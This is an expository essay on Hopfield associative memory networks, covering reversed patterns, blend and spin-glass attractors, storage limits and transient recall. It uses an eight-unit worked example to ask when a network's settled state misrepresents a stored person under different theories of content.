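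The reversed pattern, `----++++`, is a spurious state by the usual definition because nobody stored it. But the Hebbian rule uses only products of two units' values, which do not change when both values change sign, so storing `----++++` instead of A would have given exactly the same weights. Which of the two was stored is a fact about the network's history that cannot be recovered from its weights.

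Hopfield regarded this symmetry as inessential and counted the reversals among the nominal memories. His network with five memories therefore had ten nominal stable states, and he took chance performance in the nearness test to be one in ten. When he started the same network from random states, about 85 per cent of trials ended in one of the ten, 10 per cent ended in stable states with no obvious meaning, and the remaining 5 per cent ended very near an assigned memory. The first figure would have been much lower if he had treated reversals as failures.

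Whether a reversal is a failure depends on how someone reads it. Unit 1 happens to be +1 in A, B and C, so a reader who knows this can check it first. If it is −1, the reader reverses all eight values before looking up the name, so `----++++` gives "Anna" as reliably as A does. A reader who doesn't use this convention finds no entry for the state. A third reader, who displays the units as pixels, sees a negative of Anna's photograph and may well recognise her.

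So a state that nobody stored can have the same content as a stored one. For a reader who uses unit 1 as a marker, reaching the reversal from a cue of Anna is not a retrieval failure in any sense that matters, because the final state contains everything needed to recover the pattern. But the reader has to adopt this convention before the run. If they reversed the units only after learning that the answer should have been Anna, the result could never count as wrong.

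Lennart Gustafsson points out that spurious attractors generally have higher energy than memories, so someone who could "feel this energy" might suspect that a memory was wrong. This wouldn't work for a reversal, because it has the same energy as its original.

### When the cue stays on during recall

So far, the cue has only set the network's starting state. In *Input-Driven Dynamics for Robust Memory Retrieval in Hopfield Networks*, Betteti, Bullo and colleagues (2024) argue that this suits an algorithm better than a brain, because external input keeps arriving while neurons respond. They also note that the literature does not explain how an input becomes a starting state.

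The simplest alternative is to add each unit's cue value, multiplied by a strength $k$, to its input throughout recall. We can work out the effect for the cue `++++---+` from the inputs in the earlier table. Unit 1 had an input of −1/8 and unit 8 an input of −5/8, although both had the value +1.

- If $k$ is below 1/8, both units can still flip, and the result still depends on which of them updates first.
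- If $k$ is between 1/8 and 5/8, the added input keeps unit 1 in place but is too weak to keep unit 8 in place. The network reaches A in any update order.
- If $k$ is above 5/8, neither unit flips, and the network stays in the cue.

A persistent cue therefore improves recall if it is weak but prevents recall if it is strong. With a strong cue, the settled state is a copy of the cue, including its errors, so it would be odd to say that it represents Anna's stored pattern.

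Hopfield also suggested that anyone building such a memory in silicon could hold the known units fixed and let only the others change. In the eight-unit network, if units 1 to 4 stay at +1, the other four always settle at −1, whatever their starting values and update order. The result is A, with half the pattern copied from the cue and half supplied by the weights. This method works well when part of the cue is missing but badly when part is wrong, because the network can't correct a unit that is held fixed.

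Betteti and colleagues propose something different, in which the input changes the weights. Each stored pattern gets a saliency $\alpha_\mu$, the sum over all units of the pattern's value times the input's value, and its contribution to the weights grows in proportion. The units take continuous values. A pattern $\xi^\mu$ can then be an equilibrium only if its saliency is greater than 1, and the equilibrium has the form $\gamma_\mu \xi^\mu$, where the amplitude $\gamma_\mu$ satisfies

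$$\gamma_\mu = \alpha_\mu\,\psi(\gamma_\mu)$$

and $\psi$ is the function that turns a unit's internal value into its output. If $\psi$ is the hyperbolic tangent, a saliency of 3/2 gives an amplitude of about 1.3, and a saliency of 9/4 gives about 2.2.

In this model, if only one pattern has a saliency above 1, almost every starting state leads to that pattern or its reversal, so the starting state matters even less than before. But changing the continuing input can now alter the final state without changing which pattern the network recalls. The signs of the units identify the stored pattern, and the amplitude shows how strongly the current input supports it. We can reasonably say that such a state represents both Anna and how clearly she appears in the current photograph. However, the amplitude records only one number about the input, so two differently damaged photographs with the same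 saliency give the same result.

The continuing input also creates a new kind of error. If the photograph changes from Anna to Boris while Anna's pattern remains stable, a network without noise stays in Anna's pattern. In simulations by Betteti and colleagues, random noise pushed the network out of the old state and into the one the new input favoured, after a brief delay. They think this delay could help a system ignore momentary glitches. During the delay, the state is wrong only if it is meant to show who is in view now rather than who was there a moment ago.

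Brains may need one network that responds to what is in view and another that holds on to what was seen earlier. Rolls (2010) writes in *Attractor networks* that the inferior temporal cortex, a visual area, has to respond to every new object, so it can't also hold on to one seen several seconds earlier. Rolls assigns that task to a separate network in the prefrontal cortex, whose internal connections must be stronger than its connections to the visual area. The two networks could settle in matching states even though the visual network's target is the object now in view and the prefrontal network's target is the earlier object.

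*Memory flows* (Betteti, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent version in which slow feedback from the network's own recall replaces the external input after the start. While the network is in A, the feedback gradually weakens A and strengthens the next pattern on a fixed list of permitted transitions, until the network jumps to that pattern. If B comes next, its only cue is the recall of A. It is more plausible that B always represents Boris than that it represents its cue, so recalling Anna would merely trigger the recall of Boris. If settled states represented their cues, B would represent Anna's pattern in this sequence and Boris's damaged photograph when that was the cue.

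### What follows under each rule

The version of covariation in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* gives A the content Anna after both correct and wrong-basin recall, because a damaged copy of her pattern is the most likely source of A. Turning A into its reversal, `----++++`, takes eight errors, but turning B or C into it takes only four. If cues are ordinary damaged photographs, the reversal is a better sign of Boris or Carla than of Anna, and since those two are tied, the rule gives it no single content. A reader who uses unit 1 as a marker would read the reversal as Anna and be wrong most of the time.

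Function theories avoid this conflict because, on these theories, the content depends on which reading contributed to the system's past success. If a robot had learned to reverse the units whenever unit 1 was −1, and this had helped it find Anna, the reversal would mean Anna even when Boris caused it. If the robot's learning had never involved reversals, the reversal would probably have no content. The same approach favours the stored pattern as the content when the task is identification, and the object in view when the task is to follow a changing scene.

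Structural resemblance contributes little. Replacing Anna with Dora changed what the network recalled but left every overlap between stored patterns at zero. Reversing all the patterns together also preserves their overlaps.

Bickhard's requirement that a system be able to detect its own errors gives the least support to calling wrong-basin recall a misrepresentation. A correct recall, a wrong-basin recall and a reversal all have the same energy, so the isolated network has no signal to distinguish them. Continuing input provides at least a partial signal. When Boris replaces Anna in front of the camera, Anna's saliency falls, and the amplitude of her pattern falls with it. A later stage that read the amplitude could respond to the drop by looking again. It would still miss the error if damage made a photograph of Boris look like Anna, since that input would strongly support her pattern.

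For Egan, "it recognised Anna" is a good gloss on the first four runs. When the network settles in the wrong basin, "it mistook Boris for Anna" explains why the user telephoned the wrong person, while "it found the nearest stored pattern" explains why the network settled where it did. Both descriptions are true of that run, but only the first describes an error.

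## A stable blend of three stored patterns

About 10 per cent of Hopfield's runs from random starts ended in "stable states of no obvious meaning", and he reported nothing more about them. Three years later, *Spin-glass models of neural networks* (Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky, 1985) showed that large networks storing a few patterns have extra stable states, each a specific mixture of the stored patterns. According to Yampolskaya and Mehta, mixtures of an odd number of patterns are the most common spurious attractors.

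Hopfield did not list the states in his 10 per cent, so nobody can now tell whether they were mixtures. But a state that looks meaningless can be a simple combination of stored patterns, and knowing which patterns it combines makes it more tempting to say that the state is about them.

### A majority vote that reproduces itself

The simplest mixture comes from a vote among three patterns. At each unit, take the value that at least two of the three patterns have. For A, B and C this gives a state M:

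```
unit   1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8
A      +  +  +  +  -  -  -  -
B      +  +  -  -  +  +  -  -
C      +  -  +  -  +  -  +  -
M      +  +  +  -  +  -  -  -
```

M matches each pattern at six units and differs at two, so its overlap with each is (6 − 2)/8 = 1/2. *Recurrent neuronal networks* (Kleinfeld, 2022) shows that the overlap is the same for random patterns in a large network. In that case, M differs from A only where B and C both differ from A, which happens at about a quarter of the units, so the overlap is about 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2.

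To see whether M is settled, we can put these overlaps into the formula for a unit's input:

$$h_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_i + B_i + C_i) - \tfrac{3}{8}M_i.$$

At units 1 and 8 all three patterns agree, so the bracket is +3 or −3 and the input has size 9/8. At the other six units one pattern differs from the other two, so the bracket is +1 or −1 and the input has size 1/8. Each input has the same sign as that unit's value in M, so no unit changes. In state A every input has size 5/8, so M is more stable than A at units 1 and 8 but much less stable at the other six.

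The blend's energy is 3/2 − 4 × (1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4) = −1.5, whereas A's is −2.5. In a large network, these energies are about −3N/8 and −N/2. Kleinfeld says the blend's minimum is a quarter as deep as a stored pattern's, but this counts only one pattern's contribution. Including the other two makes it three quarters as deep. Larger squared overlaps lower the energy, even when more than one of them is nonzero, which is why Dehghani considers it too strong to say that "energy minima are memories".

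Each of the three patterns can enter the vote either as stored or reversed, which gives eight mixtures among the network's fourteen settled states. The number of mixtures grows quickly as more patterns are stored. Ten patterns form 120 possible trios, each with eight combinations of signs, so there are 960 three-way mixtures, compared with ten patterns and their ten reversals.

Two patterns can't form a stable blend by majority vote, because they tie at every unit where they disagree. For example, the state `++++++--` has an overlap of 1/2 with both A and B and 0 with C. The contributions of A and B cancel at units 3 to 6. Because units have no self-connections, each of these four receives an input of size 3/8 opposing its current value, so the network leaves this state. In a large network, the inputs at the tied units are close to zero. If the overlap with A becomes even slightly larger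 than the overlap with B, the inputs at all those units push them towards A's values, and the difference grows until the network reaches A.

Mathematicians had proofs for the simplest mixtures by the 1990s, but most of what physicists knew about mixtures came from simulations and non-rigorous calculations. Gayrard (2025), in *Mixed Memories in Hopfield Networks*, proved that a much wider class of odd mixtures are settled states, provided that the number of stored patterns grows no faster than a constant times $N/\ln N$. The proof replaces random patterns with a fixed table in which every possible combination of signs appears exactly once. For three patterns, the rows of that table are A, B and C. If a large network stores three random patterns, about an eighth of its units match each column, so the eight-unit network gives the right overlaps for the large one.

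Gayrard's class also includes unequal blends. For example, five patterns can form a settled state with overlaps of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/4. Where the first two patterns agree, each unit takes their shared value, and every other unit takes the majority value of the remaining three. Gayrard conjectures that, when the number of patterns is small enough, every local minimum is either a stored pattern or a mixture from this class, up to reversals.

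### How a damaged copy of A ends in a blend

From the damaged copy `++++---+`, the network misses A and settles in `-+++---+` if unit 1 updates before unit 8. This state, which we can call X, is also a majority vote, but between A and the reversals of B and C:

```
A             + + + + - - - -
B reversed    - - + + - - + +
C reversed    - + - + - + - +
X             - + + + - - - +
```

The damage to Anna's photograph also involves Boris and Carla because all three patterns have −1 at unit 8. The error there makes the cue slightly unlike B and C, with an overlap of −1/4 with each. When unit 1 flips, the overlap with A falls from 3/4 to 1/2, while the overlaps with B and C go from −1/4 to −1/2. The sum of the squared overlaps rises from 11/16 to 12/16, so the flip lowers the energy even though it takes the network further from A.

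For every copy of A with one error, the outcome also depends on which of two units updates first. The eight units form four pairs (1 and 8, 2 and 7, 3 and 6, 4 and 5) whose members have opposite values in all three patterns. The network returns to A if the wrong unit updates before its partner, and settles in a blend if the partner updates first.

| Error in the copy of A | Blend it can reach | Overlap with A | Overlap with B | Overlap with C |
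|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 or 8 | `-+++---+` (X) | +1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Unit 2 or 7 | `+-++--+-` | +1/2 | −1/2 | +1/2 |
| Unit 3 or 6 | `++-+-+--` | +1/2 | +1/2 | −1/2 |
| Unit 4 or 5 | `+++-+---` (M) | +1/2 | +1/2 | +1/2 |

If the units update in random order, both outcomes are equally likely. A fixed order removes the randomness but makes the result depend on an arbitrary choice of order. Updating from unit 8 down to unit 1 corrects errors at units 5 to 8 and turns errors at units 1 to 4 into blends. Updating from unit 1 up to unit 8 does the opposite.

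This sensitivity to order comes from the small size of the network. Suppose we give every unit a copy with the same value in each pattern, making sixteen units, and damage both copies of unit 8. The overlaps are the same as before, but removing the self-connections has only half the effect. Unit 1's input is now +1/16 instead of −1/8, so it keeps its correct value, and the network returns to A whatever order the units update in.

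*Stochastic Thermodynamics of Associative Memory* (2026) reports that the chance of a randomly damaged memory starting in a mixture's basin tends to zero as the network grows, because a mixture needs substantial overlap with several memories at once. A large network is more likely to reach a mixture from a cue that resembles several memories, or from no particular cue. In *Statistical Mechanics of Recurrent Neural Networks I. Statics*, Coolen (2000) simulated a network of 841 units storing ten patterns. It recovered a pattern from a copy with 40 per cent of its units flipped, but went to a mixture from a random start. The mixture was very stable because the patterns in it resembled one another.

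### Noise, load and the type of unit

So far, units have always followed the sign of their input. In a noisy network they sometimes take the opposite value. At noise level $T$, a unit with input $h$ has an average value of $\tanh(h/T)$. If the network is large and stores only a few patterns, the overlap with a single recalled pattern satisfies $m = \tanh(m/T)$, which has a non-zero solution as long as $T$ is below 1. For a three-way blend, a quarter of the units have a unanimous vote and an input of size $3m$, and the rest have a divided vote and an input of size $m$. The overlap with each pattern therefore satisfies

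$$m = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[\tanh(3m/T) + \tanh(m/T)\right].$$

This equation also has a non-zero solution up to $T = 1$, but the blend must be stable against small changes too. If A gains slightly on B and C, the gain must die away, which requires $T > 1 - \tanh^2(m/T)$. The right-hand side measures how strongly units with a divided vote respond to a small change in input. The condition holds at low noise and fails at about $T = 0.46$, where the overlap has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.43. Amit and colleagues likewise found stable mixtures only below 0.46 of the noise level at which recall breaks down. Noise between those two levels therefore removes blends from a lightly loaded network but still lets it recall its memories.

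Storing more patterns also removes these blends. Kleinfeld gives a limit of about 0.03 patterns per unit for three-way mixtures, compared with about 0.138 for the memories. Other unwanted stable states remain above the lower limit, including spin-glass states, which don't substantially overlap with any memory. These limits are for very large networks. Hopfield's network of 30 units held five patterns, or 0.17 per unit, which is above both limits, yet most runs from random starts still ended in a memory or its reversal, so we can't use the limits to identify his unexplained states.

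Graded outputs affect the stability of blends more. Roudi and Treves (2003), in *Disappearance of Spurious States in Analog Associative Memories*, studied units that are silent below a threshold and respond in proportion to their input above it, which is closer to how real neurons fire. They found no stable two- or three-way blends when each stored pattern also had several levels of activity. When the patterns were simply on or off, blends were stable within a limited range of conditions. These included blends of two patterns, so the rule that Hopfield's units cannot stably blend an even number of patterns does not apply here. In one simulation, a network of 10,000 units started with equal overlaps with three of its four stored patterns. It usually kept all three overlaps when the patterns were on-off, but always ended up with only one when they had three levels.

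Roudi and Treves call stable mixtures "almost a pathological feature" of binary coding, and say that their result casts doubt on theories that use spurious states to explain disordered speech in schizophrenia. The result also matters for function theories of content, because if brains rarely settle in such blends, evolution has had little opportunity to give any part of a brain the function of reading them.

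A network can also pass through a blend without staying there. *Statistical mechanics of vector Hopfield network near and above saturation* (2025) simulates networks in which each unit is a direction in a space of several dimensions instead of a plus or a minus. When they started partly aligned with a mixture of three patterns, the networks first moved toward the mixture and then left it for one of the three. Reading such a network too early would therefore give a blend, even though the network does not settle in one.

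### What a reader could take the blend to mean

For M to represent Anna, Boris and Carla together, something would have to use it to recover all three. *Networks of neural networks* (Agliari, Alessandrelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this. It takes a majority vote of three patterns as input and aims to return the three originals. The system consists of three Hopfield networks that store the same patterns. Connections within each network pull it toward a stored pattern, while connections between networks have the opposite sign, which discourages them from settling in the same one. The blend acts on all three networks throughout. Agliari and colleagues worked out when each network can settle in a different component, and ran simulations with 5,000 units per network and 50 patterns. One drawback is that the connections between networks also favour states in which one network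 holds a pattern and another holds its reversal.

With a reader like this, M would be true of a photograph that superimposed all three faces and false of a damaged photograph of Anna alone. Covariation supports the same interpretation in a large network, where a damaged copy of one photograph almost never leads to the blend. If people sometimes present composite photographs, a composite of the three is therefore the blend's most likely cause. How much information the blend gives the reader depends on how many patterns the network stores. With ten patterns, the blend identifies one of 120 possible trios, but with three there is only one trio, so blends can differ only in the signs of the patterns they combine.

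Still, being able to recover all three patterns from M doesn't mean that M represents all three wherever it occurs. For Shea, a state represents something only if the system exploits the relation between them. The eight-unit network has no second stage that separates the blend, so unless a user separates it, M overlaps with B and C without representing them.

Coolen writes that the final state can be interpreted as the pattern the network recognised from its input. A simple way to apply this to every final state is to name the stored pattern with the largest overlap. For X, that pattern is A, so the reader correctly names Anna, even though the network failed to restore her pattern. For M, all three patterns tie, and for each of the other two blends in the table, Anna's pattern ties with one other person's.

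If the cue is a copy of A with one random error and the reader breaks ties at random, a blend leads to the right name with probability (1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3)/4 = 7/12. The network restores A in half of all runs, but the reader names Anna in 19/24 of all runs, or about 79 per cent. Not every blend should therefore be counted as an error about the person.

The result changes if the reader first checks unit 1 and reverses the state whenever that unit is −1. This convention works well for fully reversed patterns, but it turns X into `+---+++-`, which has an overlap of 1/2 with B and C and −1/2 with A. The reader would then choose between Boris and Carla and would always be wrong. The network, the cue and the settled state are the same under both reading rules.

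A more cautious reader could treat a tie as a list of possibilities, so that M means "Anna, Boris or Carla". This reading is true if the photograph shows any of the three, but it can still be false, for example if the photograph shows Dora.

**Their average.** M is not literally an average. The average of A, B and C is 1 at unit 1 and 1/3 at unit 2, whereas M has +1 at both and so loses the difference between a unanimous vote and a divided one. But if each unit recorded one feature of a face, someone might want to know which features most of the three people have. M gives the right answer at all eight units. As a description of Anna it would be wrong at two units, so its accuracy depends on whether its target is the group or one member. X is a poor average, because Boris and Carla entered it reversed, and it gives the wrong majority at four of the eight units. In an unequal blend of five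 patterns, some people count for more than others, so a reader who wanted the group's typical features would be misled there too. (Modern Hopfield networks can produce actual weighted averages, which raise a different set of questions.)

M and X represent nothing if a program looks up the final state in a list of three patterns and their names. Neither state is on the list, so the user gets no name and has nothing to believe or act on. A state that means "none of these" is different. In one variant, Hopfield raised every unit's threshold so that cues unlike any memory were likely to lead to the state with all units silent, which he described as positive recognition that the cue was unfamiliar. That state would be false if the cue did come from a memory, whereas a state that is simply missing from the list can't be false.

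### Misrepresentation or failed retrieval

Reading the units as features gives the clearest case for misrepresentation. Suppose +1 at unit 1 means "wears glasses" and +1 at unit 8 means "has a beard". Anna, Boris and Carla all wear glasses and have no beard. X describes someone with a beard and no glasses, so a user who relies on it to find Anna may fail to recognize her. The reading rule was in place before the run, the user wanted to know about Anna, and the description doesn't fit her. The description also explains why the user looked for someone with a beard, which a blank result could not. In Cummins's terms, the error is unforced, because the network had a correct pattern for Anna and could have reached it from the same cue.

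Roudi and Treves give an example with the same structure, in which a memory network also keeps track of where things are. If it receives images of a horse and a donkey close together, and it has a spurious attractor for a mule, it may retrieve two mules standing side by side. If the user acts on states like this one by treating the animals as mules, the state falsely represents the horse and donkey as mules. But if there had been a mule in view, the same state could have been correct, even though nobody stored a mule pattern. The stored patterns that make up a blend therefore don't determine what it represents.

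One objection is that the feature rule applies too widely. It gives a content to all 256 states of the eight-unit network, including the damaged cue, which already described Anna as having a beard before the run started. So neither the vote nor the stability of X makes the description false. That is correct, but X's description of Anna is still false, and X is the state that reaches the user. The objection does show that X misrepresents Anna because of how someone reads its units. The involvement of Boris and Carla explains how the description came about, but doesn't make it a description of them.

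One argument that a blend is merely a failed retrieval is that it arises as a by-product. The designer wanted minima only at A, B and C, but the network has others because the energy adds up squared overlaps. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, from 2026, describes spurious states as defects that researchers tried to remove for most of the field's history. It cites "unlearning", a method Hopfield and others proposed in 1983 to raise the energy of spurious states while leaving the memories intact. On a function theory, a by-product that nobody uses and engineers try to eliminate is unlikely to have the job of indicating anything. On this view, a recall that ends in a blend retrieves no memory at all, unlike one that ends in Boris's pattern, which retrieves the wrong memory.

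This argument works when the reader has only a list of stored patterns, but it is weaker when the reader has a general rule. In Millikan's example of the honeybee, the rule relating the angle of a dance to the direction of nectar gives content even to a dance at a new angle, which evolution never selected. Likewise, a feature rule or a rule of naming the closest pattern can cover blends that nobody planned. Trying to remove something also doesn't show that it has no meaning. Editors remove misprints, including some that turn one sentence into another that is clear but false.

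X therefore represents someone only if the reader's rule already covers states that nobody stored. With a list of three names, X is a retrieval failure and misrepresents nobody. With the feature rule, it misrepresents Anna. If the reader names the closest pattern, X correctly identifies her, although retrieval has still failed. Saying afterwards that the network "confused three people" describes how the blend arose but does not show that it meant anything to the user.

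## Stable states that match no memory, and the signs that mark them

A blend resembles the few patterns that went into it. A Hopfield network that stores many patterns also has stable states that resemble none of them to any useful degree, and if it stores too many, almost all of its stable states are of this kind.

### Interference and the storage limit

Suppose a large network stores $p$ random patterns in $N$ units and is in the state A. Each unit receives a signal of size 1 in favour of its value in A, plus interference from the other patterns. Their contributions are as often positive as negative, so the interference averages zero, but its typical size is $\sqrt{p/N}$. A unit flips away from its value in A when the interference opposes the signal and exceeds 1 in size. With 5 patterns per 100 units, the interference has a typical size of 0.22, and about four units in a million flip.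 With 13.8 patterns per 100 units, it is 0.37, and about one unit in 280 flips.

Hopfield made the same calculation for his 1-and-0 units, which are noisier. For ten patterns in 100 units, it gave each memory a 40 per cent chance of being stable with no errors, and in his simulation 60 per cent were. With 15 patterns, about half the memories moved to stable states with fewer than five errors, and the rest moved to quite different states. He put the limit at about 0.15 patterns per unit.

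One wrong unit in 280 hardly sounds like a collapse. The trouble is that errors feed back. The units that go wrong are those that other patterns pushed, so each error moves the state slightly towards those patterns and makes their interference stronger. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, calculated where this process stops. Write $\alpha$ for $p/N$ and $r$ for the factor by which feedback multiplies the variance of the interference. In a noiseless network, the overlap $m$ between the final state and the memory satisfies

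$$m = \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{2\alpha r}}\right), \qquad r = \frac{1}{(1-C)^2}, \qquad C = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\alpha r}}\; e^{-m^2/(2\alpha r)},$$

where erf, the error function, converts a ratio of signal to noise into an average agreement between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 0.138$ these equations still have a solution with $m = 0.967$, so fewer than 2 per cent of the units are wrong, and $r$ is about 1.5. Above that load there is no solution except $m = 0$. Recall therefore doesn't fade away as memories accumulate. It is nearly perfect just below the limit and has no stable state just above it, a change that physicists call the blackout catastrophe.

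Hopfield had already noticed that adding memories beyond the limit makes all the old ones irretrievable, unless the network has some way to forget. One crude way is to cap each weight at ±3, so that the network keeps recent memories and loses older ones.

### States that trap the network

The solution with $m = 0$ describes spin-glass states, named after magnetic alloys with a similar disorder. Amit and colleagues call them "truly 'spurious'" because they have no sizeable overlap with any pattern. But they are related to the blends. A majority vote resembles each of its patterns less as it includes more of them, with an overlap of 1/2 for three patterns and 3/8 for five. The sum of the squared overlaps, which determines the energy, falls from 0.75 to 0.70 and then towards $2/\pi$, or about 0.64. At very light loads, the spin-glass states have exactly the energy that the blends approach in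 this limit. Amit and colleagues took this as a sign that blends of ever more patterns merge into the spin-glass states.

So "no overlap" means no large one. In a network of 1,000 units with 100 patterns, a randomly chosen state has a typical overlap of about 0.03 with each pattern. By the formula of Amit and colleagues, a spin-glass state has about 0.11, sometimes positive and sometimes negative. None of these overlaps is worth anything alone, but a hundred of their squares add up to 1.24, compared with about 1.1 for a correctly recalled memory. The spin-glass state therefore has the lower energy. (The calculation uses an approximation that is known to fail for these states at low noise, and an exact one should give them a somewhat higher energy.)

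Such states exist at every load, and between 0.051 and 0.138 patterns per unit they have lower energy than the memories. High energy barriers still surround the memories at these loads, so a cue close enough to a memory still retrieves it. But Gustafsson's suggestion that an unusually high energy could indicate a false memory fails over more than half the range of loads at which the network can recall anything.

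### Whether such a state has anything to be wrong about

Some researchers describe these attractors as representations. According to *AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences* (2023), strongly correlated memories merge, which introduces "incorrect representation, called spurious attractors". Hopfield saw this kind of merger when he stored eight memories in a network of 100 units. Two of the memories differed in only ten units, and their minima often fused. If those two memories stand for similar people, the fused state can fairly naturally be said to represent one or the other without specifying which. A spin-glass state does not arise from such a pair, and calling it an incorrect representation assumes that it represents something.

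When the final state matches no memory, a program that looks it up in a list of names finds no entry, and the user learns nothing false. A program that names the stored pattern with the largest overlap always produces a name. In the network with 100 patterns, that overlap will typically be a little under 0.3, and chance determines which person it belongs to. A user who telephones that person has been misinformed, under a rule that was fixed before the run. The designer can easily avoid this by having the program give no name when the largest overlap is below 0.4, which would reject most spin-glass states and still accept every good recall.

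The feature rule, on which each unit records a feature such as glasses or a beard, has no such escape, because it makes every state a description. A spin-glass state would then describe a definite person and get roughly half of Anna's details right. It would be like a medical questionnaire filled in by tossing coins. A doctor who relied on the false answers could do harm, but the errors carry no information about anybody. By the standard that made the blend X misrepresent Anna, this state misrepresents her too. X's errors are different because they come from Boris and Carla, whose patterns explain why X has a beard.

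The covariation rule assigns less content to a spin-glass state. A network has so many of these states that an observer would seldom see the same one twice, and so could not tell what tends to cause it. The function rule also assigns it less, because no consumer has had the chance to learn to use it. Under all of these rules, the state's stability adds nothing to its content.

### Recall that does not last

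The final state may also be the wrong thing to examine. Clark (2026), in *Transient dynamics of associative memory models*, followed overloaded networks through time. The simulations used 20,000 units with graded outputs at a load of 0.2 patterns per unit, above the limit of about 0.13 for such units. From a partial cue, the overlap with the memory rose quickly, often to a high value, and then declined much more slowly. The stable state had gone, but the energy landscape still sloped gently near where it had been, so the network drifted slowly through that region.

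A simpler case shows why the overlap rises at all. If plus-or-minus units all update at once, starting from a cue whose errors are random, the overlap after one step is

$$m_1 = \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{m_0}{\sqrt{2\alpha}}\right).$$

This is the earlier equation with $r = 1$, because feedback has not yet begun. At a load of 0.2, a cue with an overlap of 0.5 reaches 0.74 in one step. If $r$ stayed at 1, the overlap would settle at about 0.97. Instead, the interference grows as the state picks up traces of other patterns, and there is no stable solution for the overlap to reach. Clark credits Elizabeth Gardner and colleagues with showing that a poor cue can initially improve like this at loads up to $2/\pi$, or about 0.64, more than four times the limit for stable recall.

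The best moment to read such a network comes early for very good cues, which leave little room for improvement, and later for middling ones. The energy falls fast while the overlap is rising and slowly once the overlap is declining. Reading the state when the fast fall ends would therefore probably come close to the best moment, even without knowing which memory is involved.

If the user's program reads the network early and reports Anna, recall has succeeded. The network will later drift into a state that resembles nobody, but that shouldn't count as an error, because the program has already taken its reading. The networks of vector units that pass through a blend on the way to a memory need to be read later, since an early reading catches the blend. The rule that assigns content must therefore specify when the network is read.

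Even the late state may keep a trace of the cued memory. In Clark's simulations, its overlap with that memory seemed to level off above zero, as it did in earlier simulations of two-valued units. In 20,000 units, chance overlaps are around 0.007, so a small remainder could be enough to pick out Anna. A state that appears to match no memory could then be a reliable sign of her, and a covariation rule applied to all the states with that remainder would count them as representing her. But only a reader with a copy of every stored pattern can measure the remainder, and such a reader could have compared the cue with the patterns directly. Clark also found transient recall in networks below the limit, when the cue lay outside the memory's basin.

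### When interference helps

In Hopfield's network, interference from other memories only adds noise. Benedetti, Brunel and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical increase of capacity due to spurious overlaps in attractor networks*, found a learning rule under which this interference has some benefit. *Physical Review Letters* published the work in August 2026. The "spurious overlaps" are overlaps between the current state and the memories that the network is not recalling, not spurious states.

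One learning rule was inferred from recordings of cortical neurons. As in Hopfield's rule, when a pattern drives the network, each connection changes by the product of two factors, one for the sending neuron and one for the receiving neuron. Both factors average zero over the stored patterns in Hopfield's rule, but in the inferred rule the receiving neuron's factor is negative on average. Each unwanted overlap is still tiny, but together the overlaps lower the average input to every neuron instead of cancelling.

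The reduction mostly silences neurons that should be quiet. It hardly affects those that should be strongly active during a recall, because they receive more input than they need. Neurons that should have been quiet made up 3 to 5 per cent of the strongly active neurons with the effect included, and 20 to 25 per cent when Benedetti and colleagues removed it from their equations. Having fewer wrongly active neurons reduces noise, so the network can recall more memories. These gains in capacity and clean recall are no evidence that spurious states are useful.

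Old memories fade in this model as new ones arrive. Once a memory is too old to recall, the network settles into the most recently stored memory, whatever cue it received. If Anna's photograph is too old to recall and Dora's was stored last, the network recalls Dora when shown Anna's. That final state has as much content as any successful recall, so if the target was the person in the photograph, it misrepresents her. Overload can therefore cause misrepresentation in this network, while in another it can produce a stable state with no content. With slower forgetting, the neurons' firing rates never settle, yet they stay correlated with the right memory. If only settled states counted as having content, this network would recall nothing.

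### Signs of an unfamiliar cue

Hopfield found two possible signs of a bad outcome, both of which concern the cue. One is the silent state, in which every unit is off. An unfamiliar cue tends to produce it if the designer raises every unit's threshold. In Hopfield's notation, where the weights are not divided by $N$, a unit that should be on in some memory receives an input of about $Nm/2$ from a cue with overlap $m$. With a threshold $U$, it switches on only if $m$ exceeds $2U/N$. A threshold of $N/4$ therefore requires an overlap of about one half, and the whole network falls silent if the overlap is smaller. With a threshold of zero, the silent state is still stable, but its energy is far above that of the memories and the network seldom reaches it. Hopfield calls this zero-threshold network a "forced categorizer" because it assigns every cue to something.

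The other sign still works when the network is drastically overloaded. Hopfield stored 500 patterns in 100 units, and none of them was stable, so the network couldn't recall any of them. He then counted how many units changed in a short initial period, half the average time between one unit's updates. Unfamiliar starting states changed faster, and the count distinguished them from familiar ones most of the time. According to his noise formula, this is because about 50 of the 100 units in an unfamiliar state receive an input that opposes their value, compared with about 38 in a stored pattern.

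The model of Benedetti and colleagues has a similar property, because the negative average in its learning rule makes familiar patterns evoke less activity than new ones. Each of these signs is a property of the whole group of units. Hopfield says that only neurons or devices that average over the group could read the rate of change. The silent state is easier to use because anything that reads the output also reads the sign.

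### Signs of an unstored state

Recognising that the final state itself was never stored is a different task. Anthony Robins and Simon McCallum proposed a way to do it in *A robust method for distinguishing between learned and spurious attractors* (2004), which also notes links with psychologists' work on familiarity. Their idea is to look at how the energy is spread over the units instead of at the total. McAlister, Robins and Szymanski (2025), in *Classifying States of the Hopfield Network with Improved Accuracy, Generalization, and Interpretability*, give each unit the energy

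$$E_i = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, S_i \sum_j w_{ij} S_j .$$

A negative value means that the unit's input supports its present state, and a value close to zero means that it barely does. Sorting the values from lowest to highest gives the energy profile. The stability ratio compares the two ends of this profile, which Robins and McCallum took to be the most stable tenth and the least stable tenth of the units.

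The eight-unit network shows the idea in miniature, with one unit at each end:

| State | Unit energies | Total | Least stable ÷ most stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | eight at −5/16 | −2.5 | 1 |
| A reversed | eight at −5/16 | −2.5 | 1 |
| M, the blend of A, B and C | two at −9/16, six at −1/16 | −1.5 | 1/9 |

A has a flat profile because every unit has the same support. M has a steep one because two of its units reflect a unanimous vote and the other six a narrow majority. A's reversal has the same flat profile as A, so the profile shows only whether the weights support a state evenly, not whether anyone stored it.

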